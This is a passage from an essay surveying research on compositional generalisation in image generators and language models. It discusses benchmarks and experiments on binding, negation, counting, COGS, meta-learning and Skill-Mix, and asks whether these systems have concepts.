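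Farid and colleagues speculate that continuous objectives make it easier for a network to keep the properties apart internally. Codes in a list have no distances between them, so a nearly right choice counts as just as wrong as any other wrong choice.

The original DALL·E, which drew the avocado armchair, also chose codes from a list, one after another. A small model of that type scored 38.5% on combinations one property away from the training set and 6.2% on those two away, while its continuous counterpart scored 64.1% and 46.9%. These results show that success with new combinations depends on details of training that cannot be seen in a finished picture. They do not show that DALL·E's armchairs were copies, since it learned from a far larger and more varied collection than the small model's 6,000 shapes.

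The table also shows that scores depend on how the model is instructed. In the top row, the model received a separate value for each property, so the researchers had already divided the picture into shape, colour and size. When they used text instead, DiT's score on the hardest combinations fell by half. When some of the training captions also left properties out, as ordinary captions do, it fell almost to zero. A near-perfect score with separate values therefore shows that a model can use a division into properties that someone else has made, but not that it can find the division itself.

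### Several objects at once

When a model draws a single shape on a plain background, it cannot give a property to the wrong object. In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) designed three tasks that allow more kinds of error. In the first, the model draws a sphere and a cube in specified colours. In the second, it draws between one and ten spheres of a given colour. In the third, it places a coloured sphere at one of ten angles relative to a brown one.

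Each task has a ten-by-ten grid of combinations. The researchers removed one, three, five or eight diagonals of the grid from the training set. With eight diagonals gone, the training set still includes all ten sphere colours and all ten cube colours, but it pairs each sphere colour with only two cube colours.

Accuracy on the missing combinations fell as the researchers removed more diagonals, in all three tasks and with training sets of 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 pictures. More data helped but did not stop the decline. Colours were the easiest to recombine, then counts, then spatial relations, although the models were very accurate on the spatial relations they had seen in training.

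The errors differed too. With half the grid missing, a model that should have drawn a purple object tended to draw a red or blue one, and a model that should have drawn seven spheres typically drew six or eight. In both cases the model had apparently learned something about the property, but errors with angles showed no such pattern. In another test, with everyday objects such as dogs, laptops and chairs, models often drew only one object from an unfamiliar pair.

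The same study also shows that a high score can come from memorization. When Jeong and colleagues tested counting on its own, models trained on only 2,000 pictures were nearly perfect because they had memorized the pictures. With 10,000 pictures, the models could no longer memorize everything, and accuracy dropped sharply. One such model always drew a single sphere correctly but drew ten spheres correctly only 44% of the time. Accuracy recovered at 100,000 pictures. Someone who had tested only the smallest and largest training sets would have seen two similar scores with quite different causes.

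### Commercial generators from 2022 to 2026

People noticed problems of this kind as soon as OpenAI released DALL·E 2 in 2022. Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022), in *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, observed that features mentioned in a caption usually appeared somewhere in the picture, but not always on the right object. Conwell and Ullman (2022), in *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, tested 15 basic relations, such as "in", "under" and "helping", with 75 simple prompts. They asked 169 people which of the 1,350 pictures matched their prompts. On average, people accepted 22% of the pictures, and only 17% of those for physical relations.

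Acceptance rates varied widely around the average. People accepted 87% of the pictures for "child touching a bowl" but only 11% for "a monkey touching an iguana". DALL·E 2 also drew a spoon in a cup easily, but not a cup on a spoon. Conwell and Ullman concluded that even its correct pictures probably resulted more from the many photographs of spoons in cups than from an understanding of the relation. This is the pattern described at the end of the last section, where models succeed only on cases that resemble their training examples.

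Words also affected objects that they did not describe. In *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022) found that "a fish and a gold ingot" produced a golden fish beside the ingot. Across six prompts of this type, the property spread to the other object in 97% of pictures, compared with 15% for control prompts without the word that caused it. "A bat is flying over a baseball stadium" usually produced both the animal and a baseball bat. When they asked for "a tall, long-legged, long-necked bird and a construction site", DALL·E 2 drew both the bird and the machine called a crane, although the prompt did not contain that word.

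*Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) reported higher agreement for DALL·E 3 than for DALL·E 2 on every relation tested, and above 80% for "on", "near" and "in". Conwell, Tawiah-Quashie and Ullman (2024), in *Relations, Negations, and Numbers*, found only 45% agreement for physical relations with DALL·E 3, but they used different objects and told the system not to embellish their prompts. DALL·E 3 did better with phrases that are more frequent in books, so familiarity still seemed to help.

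Negation was much harder. People judged only 12% of the pictures correct when the prompt was for something that is not a potato, or not a snail. The figure rose to 41% when ChatGPT rewrote the prompt first.

Image generators have improved greatly since then, but they still show some of the same weaknesses on benchmarks from late 2026. In *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026) compared prompts such as "a desk without a lamp" with their positive counterparts, using more than 900,000 pictures. GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image scored about 0.09 on their measure of sensitivity to negation, and models with public weights scored below 0.04. The usual error was to draw what the prompt excluded. Both commercial models now have successors, which may do better.

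*GenOlympiad* (2026) tested newer models on prompts designed to be difficult. The best of them, Google's Nano Banana Pro, scored 23.9 under strict marking and 40.0 under relaxed marking, while OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 scored 10.2 and 23.4. Having a language model rewrite the prompts helped considerably with text in pictures and with prompts that require working something out first, but very little with spatial and three-dimensional reasoning. These results are a poor guide to performance on everyday requests, but they fit the order of difficulty found in the controlled experiments, with spatial relations among the hardest problems.

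### Is a blue banana a thought?

"A blue banana and a green vase" is a typical prompt for testing image generators. *CCG Diffusion* (2026) quotes it from T2I-CompBench++, a set of 8,000 prompts. It is a good test because bananas are usually yellow. When Okawa and colleagues asked an older generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1, for pandas in unusual colours, it changed the background or the lighting rather than the panda. Park and colleagues show another generator drawing a red strawberry for the prompt "yellow strawberry".

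Even if a generator draws a blue banana every time it is asked to, we can't tell from the pictures alone whether it has had the thought that a banana is blue. A camera pointed at a banana painted blue would produce a similar picture without thinking anything. When a person draws a blue banana on request, we assume they had the thought because we know that people can also say that the banana is blue, doubt it, or wonder who painted it.

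Pictures also differ from thoughts in how they are put together. The sentence "the banana is blue" has one part that picks out the banana and another that describes it. In a picture of a blue banana on a table, the same patch of colour shows both where the banana is and that it is blue, and no way of cutting up the picture will separate the banana from its colour. The picture therefore matches several thoughts equally well, including that the banana is blue, that the blue thing is a banana, and that something curved is lying on a table.

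The picture of a panda with a blue background contains both elements of the prompt, but the wrong thing is blue. Thinking that the panda is blue takes more than having both concepts active at once. It requires applying the concept of blue to what the concept of panda picks out, which philosophers call predication. A correct picture is some evidence that the system has kept track of what is supposed to be blue. But no part of the picture predicates anything, so if the system predicates at all, it must do so in the process that produced the picture.

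Negation is even harder to express in a picture. A good picture of a desk without a lamp is just a picture of a desk. It is equally a picture of a desk without an elephant, and nothing in it means "not". Some signs forbid something by crossing out a picture of it, but the line is a symbol that people have to learn. *NegT2IBench* (2026), a benchmark of 4,800 prompts, therefore uses matched pairs in which the objects stay the same and only a statement about them changes from positive to negative. These pairs can test whether a prompt's "not" affected the picture, even though the picture itself doesn't express negation.

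People probably deal with such requests before they start to imagine anything. Conwell and colleagues suggest that someone asked to imagine something that is not a sheep first chooses a replacement, such as a shoebox, and then imagines that. The negative thought guides the choice, but the mental image contains only the shoebox. Similarly, an image generator could pass every test of negation if an earlier stage turned "not a sheep" into "a shoebox". Only that earlier stage would need to handle negation.

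### What perception and rough quantities suggest

Pictures resemble perception in some of these respects, and philosophers have long argued about whether perception has the structure of thought. Heck argued that beliefs satisfy the generality constraint but perceptual states do not, so the two must have different kinds of content. For example, someone who sees that a lemon is yellow and hears that a siren is loud can think that the lemon is loud, however silly the thought, but those perceptions aren't enough to let them perceive a lemon as loud. If image generators work more like perception than like belief, a picture of a blue banana could be a rich and accurate representation without being a thought composed of BANANA and BLUE.

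Clapp and Duhau reply much as they did about the bee. If vision and hearing each have their own grammar, a loud lemon is ungrammatical in both, so being unable to perceive one does not violate the constraint. To show that perception does violate it, one would have to identify perception's own parts and rules and find that it does not recombine those parts.

This reply would not explain away the failures in the spatial task. A red sphere at a certain angle from a brown one is the same sort of arrangement as a blue sphere at that angle, and the model had drawn spheres of both colours in other positions. So if its pictures have any grammar of colours and positions, that grammar allows the combination the model failed to draw. The failure is therefore evidence against a general ability to place objects, whether or not Heck's argument is right.

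Beck's argument about analogue magnitudes is closer to what happens with counting. Creatures that estimate quantities without counting can tell two quantities apart only if the ratio between them is large enough. Such a creature might represent 10 dots as fewer than 20, and 11 as fewer than 22, but be unable to represent 10 as fewer than 11. It has all the apparent parts of that comparison but cannot put them together. If the imprecision lies in the representations themselves, the creature never had a separate concept of TEN. Its failure would then differ from a performance limit, such as a reader's trouble with a long sentence, because extra time or memory would not remove it.

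Image generators make similar errors. The models that Jeong and colleagues trained were typically off by one, and high counts were the first to go wrong. Conwell and colleagues found that DALL·E 3 had particular trouble with numbers above three. A model that draws eight fish when asked for nine may have a state that tracks roughly how many fish there should be. Such a state can be useful and can combine with many colours and objects, but it is not the concept NINE if it does not distinguish nine from eight. With enough training pictures, however, the small models that Jeong and colleagues trained did learn to count to ten quite reliably.

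### Does the structure come from the text?

Most image generators use a separate text encoder to turn the prompt into lists of numbers for the image network. Some systems also have a language model that rewrites the prompt first. These components process sentences, which have a subject, a predicate and sometimes a "not", so they might contain the structure that the picture lacks.

The results for negation support this. Having ChatGPT rewrite the prompts more than tripled DALL·E 3's score, although most rewrites only suggested additional objects and still mentioned the unwanted one. In about 13% of cases, ChatGPT replaced the unwanted object outright, and Conwell and colleagues expected those prompts to work almost always. The image network then received an ordinary request, such as one for an apple, with no "not" in it.

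A text encoder can also lose structure that was in the sentence. OpenAI's researchers suspected that DALL·E 2 mixed up properties because it relied on CLIP, the model that matches pictures with captions, whose numerical summaries do not explicitly record which property belongs to which object. DiT's scores dropped when Farid and colleagues replaced separate values with CLIP's encoding of a caption, which suggests the same problem. *CCG Diffusion* tries to make up for such losses by parsing the prompt's grammar.

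But Jeong and colleagues found that better encoders helped only somewhat. They gave their image networks an encoder that already kept the properties apart and, in another experiment, used CLIP. In both cases, accuracy still fell as they removed more combinations from training. The image network also has to use the structure it receives, and it often failed to do so with unfamiliar spatial relations.

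The image network therefore shouldn't be credited with everything the whole system gets right. If a language model infers that the banana is blue, and the image network only has to colour in a shape, then the language model is the best candidate for having the thought. It can at least produce the sentence "the banana is not blue", and no image generator can draw what that sentence says.

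## How well do language models handle combinations they have not seen?

Any current language model can write "the banana is not blue", but the sentence is evidence of recombination only if neither it nor anything very like it appeared in the model's training text. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain why this is hard to establish. The main stage of training often uses trillions of words, which cover virtually every sentence structure in the language, so a correct answer could come from recombining familiar elements or from remembering a similar construction. Developers rarely release the training text, so outsiders usually can't check.

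Language models produce text that is absent from their training data, so they don't only retrieve stored replies. But Millière and Buckner describe a more careful sceptic, who holds that models do well on cases close to their training examples and become unreliable further away. Testing this claim requires some estimate of how far a test case is from the training examples. Researchers can either train a small model on an artificial dataset with gaps they chose, or count the possible combinations and argue that no training set could contain most of them.

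### Hedgehogs and burning cakes

Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, took the first approach. They created about 24,000 training examples, most of them simple English sentences paired with formulas for their meanings. For example, "A cat smiled" becomes

cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁).

This means that there is a cat, x₁, and a smiling event, x₂, and that the cat does the smiling. The small numbers give each word's position in the sentence, counting from zero. A network is given the sentence and must produce exactly the right formula.

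The training sentences leave two kinds of gap.

| What is new in the test | Training sentence | Test sentence |
|---|---|---|
| A known word in a familiar structure | A hedgehog ate the cake. | The baby liked the hedgehog. |
| The structure itself | Noah ate the cake on the plate. | The cake on the table burned. |

"Hedgehog" appears only as a subject in training, but many other nouns appear as objects. The network therefore has to put a known word into a familiar position, which researchers call lexical generalization. The sentence about the burning cake requires structural generalization. In training, phrases like "the cake on the plate" always follow the verb, so no training sentence has its structure.

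Kim and Linzen's networks, each with about ten million parameters, scored 96% to 99% on new sentences without such gaps. On sentences that fell into the gaps, each type of network averaged between 16% and 35%. Almost all the successes were lexical, and accuracy on new structures was at or near zero. A network five times as large did no better. Giving the networks 100 training examples of each key word, instead of one, helped considerably with familiar structures.

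Later transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, were nearly perfect at the lexical tasks but still failed almost completely at the structural ones. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes the lexical tasks as learning to fill fixed templates. Putting the hedgehog where the cake was is the kind of exchange that turns "John loves Mary" into "Mary loves John", so a network that can do this for every noun and verb has passed a real test of behavioural systematicity.

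The failure with the cake would still be serious, because someone who can think that Noah ate the cake on the table, and that the cake burned, should be able to think that the cake on the table burned.

### When the notation causes the failure

A network might understand "The cake on the table burned" and still get the formula wrong. Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) found in *ReCOGS* that the numbering was part of the cause. Phrases such as "on the plate" always came late in the training sentences, so the parts of the formula that described them always contained fairly high numbers. In the cake sentence, the phrase comes early and needs low numbers. The numbers are only labels, so changing x₁ to x₄₆ throughout a formula would not change its meaning, but the original test would mark the new formula wrong.

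Wu and colleagues therefore edited some of the training sentences, moving objects to the front and inserting "um" here and there, so that phrases appeared in more positions but the meaning stayed the same. The transformer's accuracy on sentences like the one about the cake rose from zero to about 20%. Deleting the redundant "x" and underscore from every label also helped with some lexical tasks. Accuracy rose from 62% to 81% on one task in which a name such as "Paula" appeared only on its own in training and the network then had to interpret it as an object.

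Another structural task involved sentences nested inside one another, as in "Noah knew that Emma said that the cat painted". The training set had at most two levels of nesting, while the test had between three and twelve. Kim and Linzen noticed that in 90% of the errors the network stopped writing too early. Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples to make longer ones, without nesting anything more deeply. The networks then handled deeper nesting far better than any published model had, which showed that length had been a large part of the problem.

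The improvements do not all have the same explanation. The transformer did best on the cake sentences, with 83%, after training on examples such as "A leaf painting the spaceship froze". The subject in these examples already has a phrase attached to it, so the test structure was less new. Wu and colleagues also question whether the original test was fair. A learner who has only seen such phrases after the verb might reasonably conclude that they can appear only there, since many languages treat subjects and objects differently.

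Notation can also make a test too easy. When Wu and colleagues replaced the position numbers with random ones, the networks lost a useful clue and their scores fell. In the revised test, which combined this change with several others, the transformer got only 4.5% of the cake sentences right. So although the score of zero on the original test did not prove that the networks were unable to combine the elements, there was still no evidence that they could do so reliably once the unfair obstacles were removed.

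### A language learned from fourteen examples

A child who learns to skip can soon understand "skip backwards". Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, asked whether a network could acquire this ability through practice. They invented a small language in which "dax", "wif" and "lug" stand for a red, a green and a blue circle. Three other words are instructions:

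- "Dax fep" means red, red, red, because "fep" repeats the circle before it three times.
- "Wif blicket dax" means green, red, green, because "blicket" puts the second circle between two copies of the first.
- "Dax kiki lug" means blue, red, because "kiki" reverses the order of what stands on either side.

Someone who has grasped these rules can work out "wif blicket dax kiki lug". The part before "kiki" gives green, red, green, and "kiki" moves it behind the blue circle, so the answer is blue, green, red, green.

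Lake and Baroni asked 25 people to study 14 examples and then interpret ten new instructions, which they did correctly 80.7% of the time. Their network, a transformer with only 1.4 million parameters, first practised on 100,000 sets of examples and questions, each based on a randomly generated set of rules. They then froze its parameters, so it could learn the test language only from the examples in its input. They call the method meta-learning for compositionality, because the network learns how to pick up a new language instead of learning just one.

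The network was right 82.4% of the time. When the answer was longer than any in the examples, it scored 77.8%, compared with 72.5% for people. It also made some of the same mistakes as people, such as treating every word as the name of a single circle. Lake and Baroni had included such mistakes in the training at about the rate at which people made them, which makes the resemblance less impressive. In the best of ten training runs, the network got every answer right when it always chose its most probable response.

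*Explainability Through Systematicity* reports that Paul Smolensky, who had defended neural networks against Fodor and Pylyshyn in the 1980s, called the work a "breakthrough in the ability to train networks to be systematic". The method reduced the error rate on the lexical tasks in COGS to less than 1%, but every answer on the structural tasks was wrong. Lake and Baroni acknowledge that the method works only when a new task resembles the tasks the network has practised.

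In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) argue that the network was inconsistent even on the kind of task it had practised. They tested it on 100 other random instructions in the same language, each with every possible pairing of words and colours. It got 51 right with every pairing, 24 with only some, and 25 with none. In one case, changing a single colour word in an instruction that the network had got right caused errors.

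The network's success also depended on which colour it had seen only in isolation. For one instruction, accuracy was 62% when that colour was green and 16% when it was yellow. This counts against the claim that the network had learned a rule for repeating or rearranging circles, since such a rule would apply equally to all colours. In Evans's terms, it suggests that the network did not use a single ability for every colour.

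The network's training included rules that repeated something between two and eight times. It could not learn to repeat a word nine times, or even to leave it unchanged. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained new networks without any fourfold repetition, those networks could not reliably repeat things four times, although they had practised three and five. Goodale and Mascarenhas did not give these tests to people, but they expect people to do much better. That seems likely for fourfold repetition but is less obvious for the long instructions, since people got about a fifth of the original instructions wrong.

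Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, doubt that the tasks were new. Lake and Baroni had used 200 separate sets of tasks to monitor the training. In 179 of them, the instruction words had a combination of meanings that also occurred in the training data, ignoring which word had which meaning. The network could therefore have memorized the combinations and only matched the words to the meanings. On its worst set, it was right only 41% of the time and kept confusing a word for "twice" with one for "thrice".

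The point about memorized combinations does not apply to the comparison with people, because Lake and Baroni kept the rules of that language out of training, even under different labels.

Goodale and Mascarenhas also object that perfect answers would not have met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. A mind that stored the meaning of each sentence separately, like one of the speakers of Evans's toy language, could also answer perfectly. But nothing about such a list explains why it is complete, and someone could delete "Bill sees Ann" without affecting "Ann sees Bill". Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know why no human mind has gaps like that. They never denied that a neural network could behave systematically.

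This objection is stronger against a theory of human thought than against a claim about one trained model. A person who became systematic only after years of schooling could use one concept in many thoughts, even though nothing in their original make-up guaranteed it. If training did the same for a network, the lack of a guarantee would not matter. One would still have to look inside the network to find out whether it had, and researchers have begun to identify mechanisms that bind properties to objects in language models.

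Ordinary language models may get similar practice without anyone planning it. Much of their training text introduces something and then reuses it, and Russin and colleagues suggest that learning to predict such text can be a kind of meta-learning. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* found that both specially trained networks and large language models could recombine elements learned from examples in their input. But even with practice on a huge range of text, GPT-4 scored only 58% on Lake and Baroni's recombination task in 2023.

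### Counting combinations

Researchers outside the companies that build leading models cannot retrain those models with a chosen subject removed from the training data. In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) therefore tried to show by counting that most of their test combinations must be new. They listed 101 language skills, including metaphor, the red herring (a distracting, irrelevant point) and modus ponens (inferring Q from P and "if P, then Q"), and 100 uncommon topics, such as sewing and duelling. A program picks a topic and *k* skills at random, and the model has to use all the skills in a few sentences on the topic. Another language model grades the result, and people check a sample of the grades. Yu and colleagues themselves took more than seven minutes on average to write such a text with four skills.

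With *N* skills to choose from, the number of different sets of *k* is

C(*N*, *k*) = *N*! / (*k*! (*N* − *k*)!).

For five skills out of 1,000, this gives

(1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) / 120 ≈ 8.25 × 10¹²,

or more than eight trillion sets. Now suppose that a model trains on ten trillion words, which make 200 billion passages of 50 words each. If every passage showed exactly five of the skills, and no two passages showed the same five, they would cover only 2.4% of the sets. A set chosen at random would almost certainly be new.

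The assumption of five skills per passage matters because a passage that showed ten would contain C(10, 5) = 252 different sets of five. If such passages were common, the training text could cover far more sets. Some skills also occur together much more often than others, but this makes a randomly chosen set less likely to be covered, because many passages repeat the same common sets.

The actual test had 101 skills, which form only about 79 million sets of five, so 200 billion passages could contain every set many times over. The argument that models had not seen the combinations therefore depends on the topics. Yu and colleagues chose topics whose names make up about one word in a million, so ten trillion words would mention sewing about ten million times. Even if each mention came with a different set of five skills, only an eighth of the sets would appear with sewing.

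Yu and colleagues more cautiously estimated that at least a third of GPT-4's correct answers with five skills, and more than half of those with six, combined skills and topic in a way that was absent from its training data. They found no comparable evidence for any other model at the time, and most of the others struggled even with three skills.

They took this to suggest that GPT-4 was more than a "stochastic parrot", a phrase from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues, now used for a system that repeats patterns from its training text without understanding them. They define a model as going beyond this if it correctly uses combinations of skills and topics that it has not seen. That is a reasonable definition of not copying, but meeting it does not show that a model understands what it writes.

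A new set of five skills can consist entirely of pairs the model has already seen. A thousand skills form 499,500 pairs, and 200 billion passages could include each pair hundreds of thousands of times. A model that can stay on topic and use one or two skills in a sentence might then use all five by writing three sentences in a row.

GPT-4's text about duelling had to combine four skills. The speaker calls the duel a "dance with steel" and says victory is as certain as an object's fall, which covers metaphor and everyday physics. The speaker then reasons that most renowned duellists are nimble, so the speaker must be too, and blames any possible defeat on uneven ground, an example of self-serving bias. The text is coherent and its boastful tone unifies it, but no skill changes how another has to be used.

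The order of the skills in a Skill-Mix request doesn't matter. "Metaphor and red herring" is the same request as "red herring and metaphor", whereas "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" express different thoughts. Even if a model scores well on Skill-Mix, the counting argument gives no evidence about whether it can keep track of who loves whom in new cases.

Being able to use a metaphor is also not the same as having the concept METAPHOR. Children use metaphors years before they can think about them as metaphors. The prompt also gave the model a definition and an example of each skill, so the test did not require it to have the concepts beforehand. GPT-4's success is good evidence against verbatim copying, and it makes it harder to defend the theory that the model relies only on closely matching examples. It does not show which concepts, if any, the model used to write about the duel.

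### Failures of recall and failures of consistency

A famous result from 2023 seemed to show that language models lacked even basic systematicity. Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that models trained on a fact in the form "A is B" often could not give it in the form "B is A", a failure they named the reversal curse. When they asked GPT-4 to name celebrities' parents, such as Tom Cruise's mother, it was right 79% of the time. When they gave it the parent's name and asked for the child, it was right only 33% of the time.

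This was mainly a problem of recall, although it looks like understanding "John loves Mary" without understanding "Mary loves John". The models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt. People have a milder version of the same trouble when they try to recite the alphabet backwards, and that doesn't show that they lack the concept of a letter. The figures also come from models that are now several generations old, so they are weak evidence about current ones.

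*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tests whether a model that can answer an easy question can also answer close variations of it. The test has 544 questions about text and pictures. One shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, and three of the four vary the wording, objects or layout of the first, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

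The five best of the 18 models got between 96% and 98% of the questions right on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across a group, their average fell to 85.8%. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Some of the weaker models nearly always got at least one answer right in a group but seldom got them all right.

The drop for the best models looks more like the result of occasional slips than of missing abilities. If a model has a 97% chance of getting each question right, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting four right in a row is 0.97⁴, or about 89%, which is not far above the observed average. If the model had instead failed every question in a few groups and none in the others, its consistency score would have stayed close to 97%. Lake and Baroni's network, by contrast, failed on a quarter of Goodale and Mascarenhas's instructions every time.

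Pictures accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the results reflect how reliably the models see more than how well they combine what they have read. The exam also wasn't built around combinations known to be missing from the models' training data. Its questions are new, but the situations they describe are ordinary, and the models may have trained on many similar ones.

*AlienBench* (2026) instead asks models to invent alien creatures, and scores how far the creatures' features depart from familiar ones. The models have to come up with the combinations themselves, so this is closer to the test of stimulus-independence suggested earlier. All ten models scored higher than the people recruited online for comparison. But the people certainly had the concepts needed to describe stranger creatures, so their lower scores do not show a lack of concepts. The higher scores are therefore weak evidence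 that the models have concepts.

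## Could a system without concepts produce the same new combinations?

The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes the most extreme candidate, a machine that looks up everything it says. A large team of programmers lists every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one person always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might choose what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the judge replies, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and so on.

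The machine has a sensible reply ready for anything a judge might type, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that behaviour never guarantees intelligence, even if we include everything a system would do in situations it never meets, because it also matters how the system produces the behaviour. The same goes for concepts, since a machine that only searches a list can print a sentence about avocados without having the concept AVOCADO. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the relevant fact about the machine is the nature of its linguistic behaviour, not of its internal processes. Anyone who takes that view has to find something wrong with the machine's conversation, although the programmers have made it as sensible as a person's.

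Block's example has much less force against trained models. He only has to show that his machine is logically possible, and he grants that its list would be absurdly long. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations of 100 such sentences, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each can store 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, too few to keep even one bit per sentence, let alone per conversation.

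The machine also never produces anything new. If it makes a clever pun, Block says, the programmers can name the colleague who thought of it. But when researchers leave blue triangles out of a small model's training set and it draws one anyway, nobody has stored that picture for it. Block exempts machines that can learn and solve problems from his objection, because he thinks their intelligence would be their own even though people built them.

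But limited memory rules out only a complete list. Block also mentions a hybrid machine, with a smaller store of conversations and some tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s, which imitated a psychiatrist. That program could turn "You don't agree with me" into a question by swapping the pronouns and adding a few words at the front. It could do the same with sentences nobody had typed before, so it produced new sentences without understanding them. Mechanisms of this kind, which generate new output instead of storing it, are the serious alternatives to concepts.

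### Adding up the parts

Addition is one of the simplest. Suppose a program has to estimate the weekly rent of holiday cottages and has three examples.

| | No sea view | Sea view |
|---|---|---|
| One bedroom | £400 | £500 |
| Two bedrooms | £550 | ? |

It can calculate the fourth rent by adding the second and third and subtracting the first:

500 + 550 − 400 = 650.

In effect, the program has learned that a sea view adds £100 and a second bedroom adds £150. It gets a sensible answer for a combination it has never encountered without needing a concept of a bedroom.

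Pictures are harder to combine by addition. If we add the pixels of a blue circle to those of a red triangle, on a black background, and subtract those of a red circle, we get a blue circle with red points where the triangle sticks out, not a blue triangle. Addition gives a blue triangle only if the model first converts the pictures into numbers that represent colour and shape separately.

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, worked out how far addition can go. They studied kernel models, which predict the answer for a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. In their models, the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share, so a red circle is as similar to a blue circle as it is to a red triangle. For a training input with two components, *a* and *b*, the output has the form

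f(*a*, *b*) = f₁(*a*) + f₂(*b*) + f₁₂(*a*, *b*).

The last term is specific to that pair and lets the model memorize any training set, however irregular. A new pair has no such term, so the model can only add f₁(*a*) and f₂(*b*), as the program does with the cottages. When inputs have three components, the model can also use the terms for any two of them that it has seen together.

Such a model can also infer that A beats C after learning that A beats B and B beats C, because it can give each competitor a number for strength. It can even handle a task in which one component, the context, determines which of two other features matters, which looks like following an "if" rule. The model has one term for each feature paired with the context, and that term is zero whenever the context makes the feature irrelevant. This works only if the training data include each feature in each context.

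What it cannot do is work out who belongs together. Suppose six people, A to F, play in two teams. The model learns that A and B are teammates, and so are B and C, and it should infer that A and C are too. Similarly, it should infer that D and F are teammates, but that A and F are opponents, as are D and C. If all four pairs are new, the model's scores must satisfy

f(A, C) + f(D, F) = f(A, F) + f(D, C),

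because both sides add up the same four numbers: f₁(A), f₁(D), f₂(C) and f₂(F). If teammates should score 1 and opponents 0, the left side should be 2 and the right side 0. No choice of numbers can achieve this.

Even when addition can solve a task, these models often fall short. They put part of what they learn into the terms for particular pairs, and that part is missing when a new pair comes along. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak. In one group of tasks, where the model has to add two hidden values, its answer for a new pair is the true sum multiplied by

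*m* = *ps* / (1 + (*p* − 2)*s*).

Here *p* is the number of values that the training set pairs with every other value, and *s* measures how strongly the model encodes single components, up to a maximum of 0.5. With *p* = 1 and *s* = 0.4, *m* is 0.67, so the model outputs 4 when the true sum is 6. With *p* = 4, it outputs about 5.3 for the same sum.

Lippl and Stachenfeld found the same kind of undershooting in larger image networks that they trained to add the values of two pictures. A formula that only added learned values also predicted these networks' answers well. Lippl and Stachenfeld did not test language models, and they note that other ways of learning could overcome the limits of kernel models.

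An adding system reuses its parts. The program adds the same £100 for every cottage with a sea view, so changing that number would change all those estimates, including the new one. Either reuse is not enough for having a concept, or having a concept takes so little that a price list can have the concept SEA VIEW. Someone who grants concepts to honeybees need not accept the second option, because a bee's record of where the nectar is can send it in different directions depending on where the bee is and what it wants, whereas the £100 is used in only one kind of calculation.

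The kernel models also do not reuse parts in the way Evans required. They have one set of numbers for the first item in a pair and another for the second. If the pairs record who loves whom, John has one number as the lover and a separate one as the beloved, and nothing links the two numbers to the same man. Using a single number for each person in both positions would not help, because the sum would then be the same for "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John".

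### Pictures assembled from patches

*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) explains why a diffusion model that learned its training task perfectly would never produce a new image. At each step, the model would estimate which training pictures the noisy image could have come from and move the image towards the most likely ones. The image would then match one of them better, so the next estimate would favour that picture more strongly, until the image became an exact copy of it.

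Real models must therefore produce new pictures because something stops them from learning the task perfectly. Kamb and Ganguli identified two such limits in convolutional networks, which pass the same small filters over every part of an image. Each pixel's update depends only on nearby pixels, and the same rule applies everywhere. With these limits, the best a network can do is estimate which training patch each small area came from. Neighbouring areas have to fit together, but distant ones can move towards patches from different pictures. Kamb and Ganguli call the result a patch mosaic.

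Their simplest example has only two training pictures, one completely black and one completely white. A perfect learner could draw only those two. A learner restricted to three-by-three-pixel patches can draw any black and white pattern in which every pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. The number of such patterns grows exponentially with the size of the picture.

The theory is a formula that generates pictures directly from the training set, without any training. Kamb and Ganguli adjusted its patch size at each stage to match trained networks, gave the formula and the networks the same starting noise, and compared the results picture by picture. They did this for four standard collections of small images of digits, clothes, faces and everyday objects. The better version of the formula matched the networks' pictures with a median r² of about 0.9 or higher, where 1 is a perfect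 match.

The formula even reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs and tops with three arms. Late in the process, each pixel depends on an area less than about five pixels wide, so a region turning into a trouser leg is unaffected by how many legs are elsewhere in the picture.

Many image generators also use attention, which lets distant parts of the picture influence one another. For a network with attention, the formula's median r² fell to 0.77, still well above the 0.48 for a formula that only copies whole training pictures. Where the patch formula produced a jumble, the network often seemed to produce a recognizable object. These networks drew pictures of at most 32 by 32 pixels and did not follow written captions. The theory therefore explains how a small network can draw something new, but not how a model draws the particular combination a user requests.

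Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, extended the idea to models that follow instructions. She trained three models on the same pictures of one to three simple objects, then asked them to place objects at more locations. The models differed only in how they received the locations:
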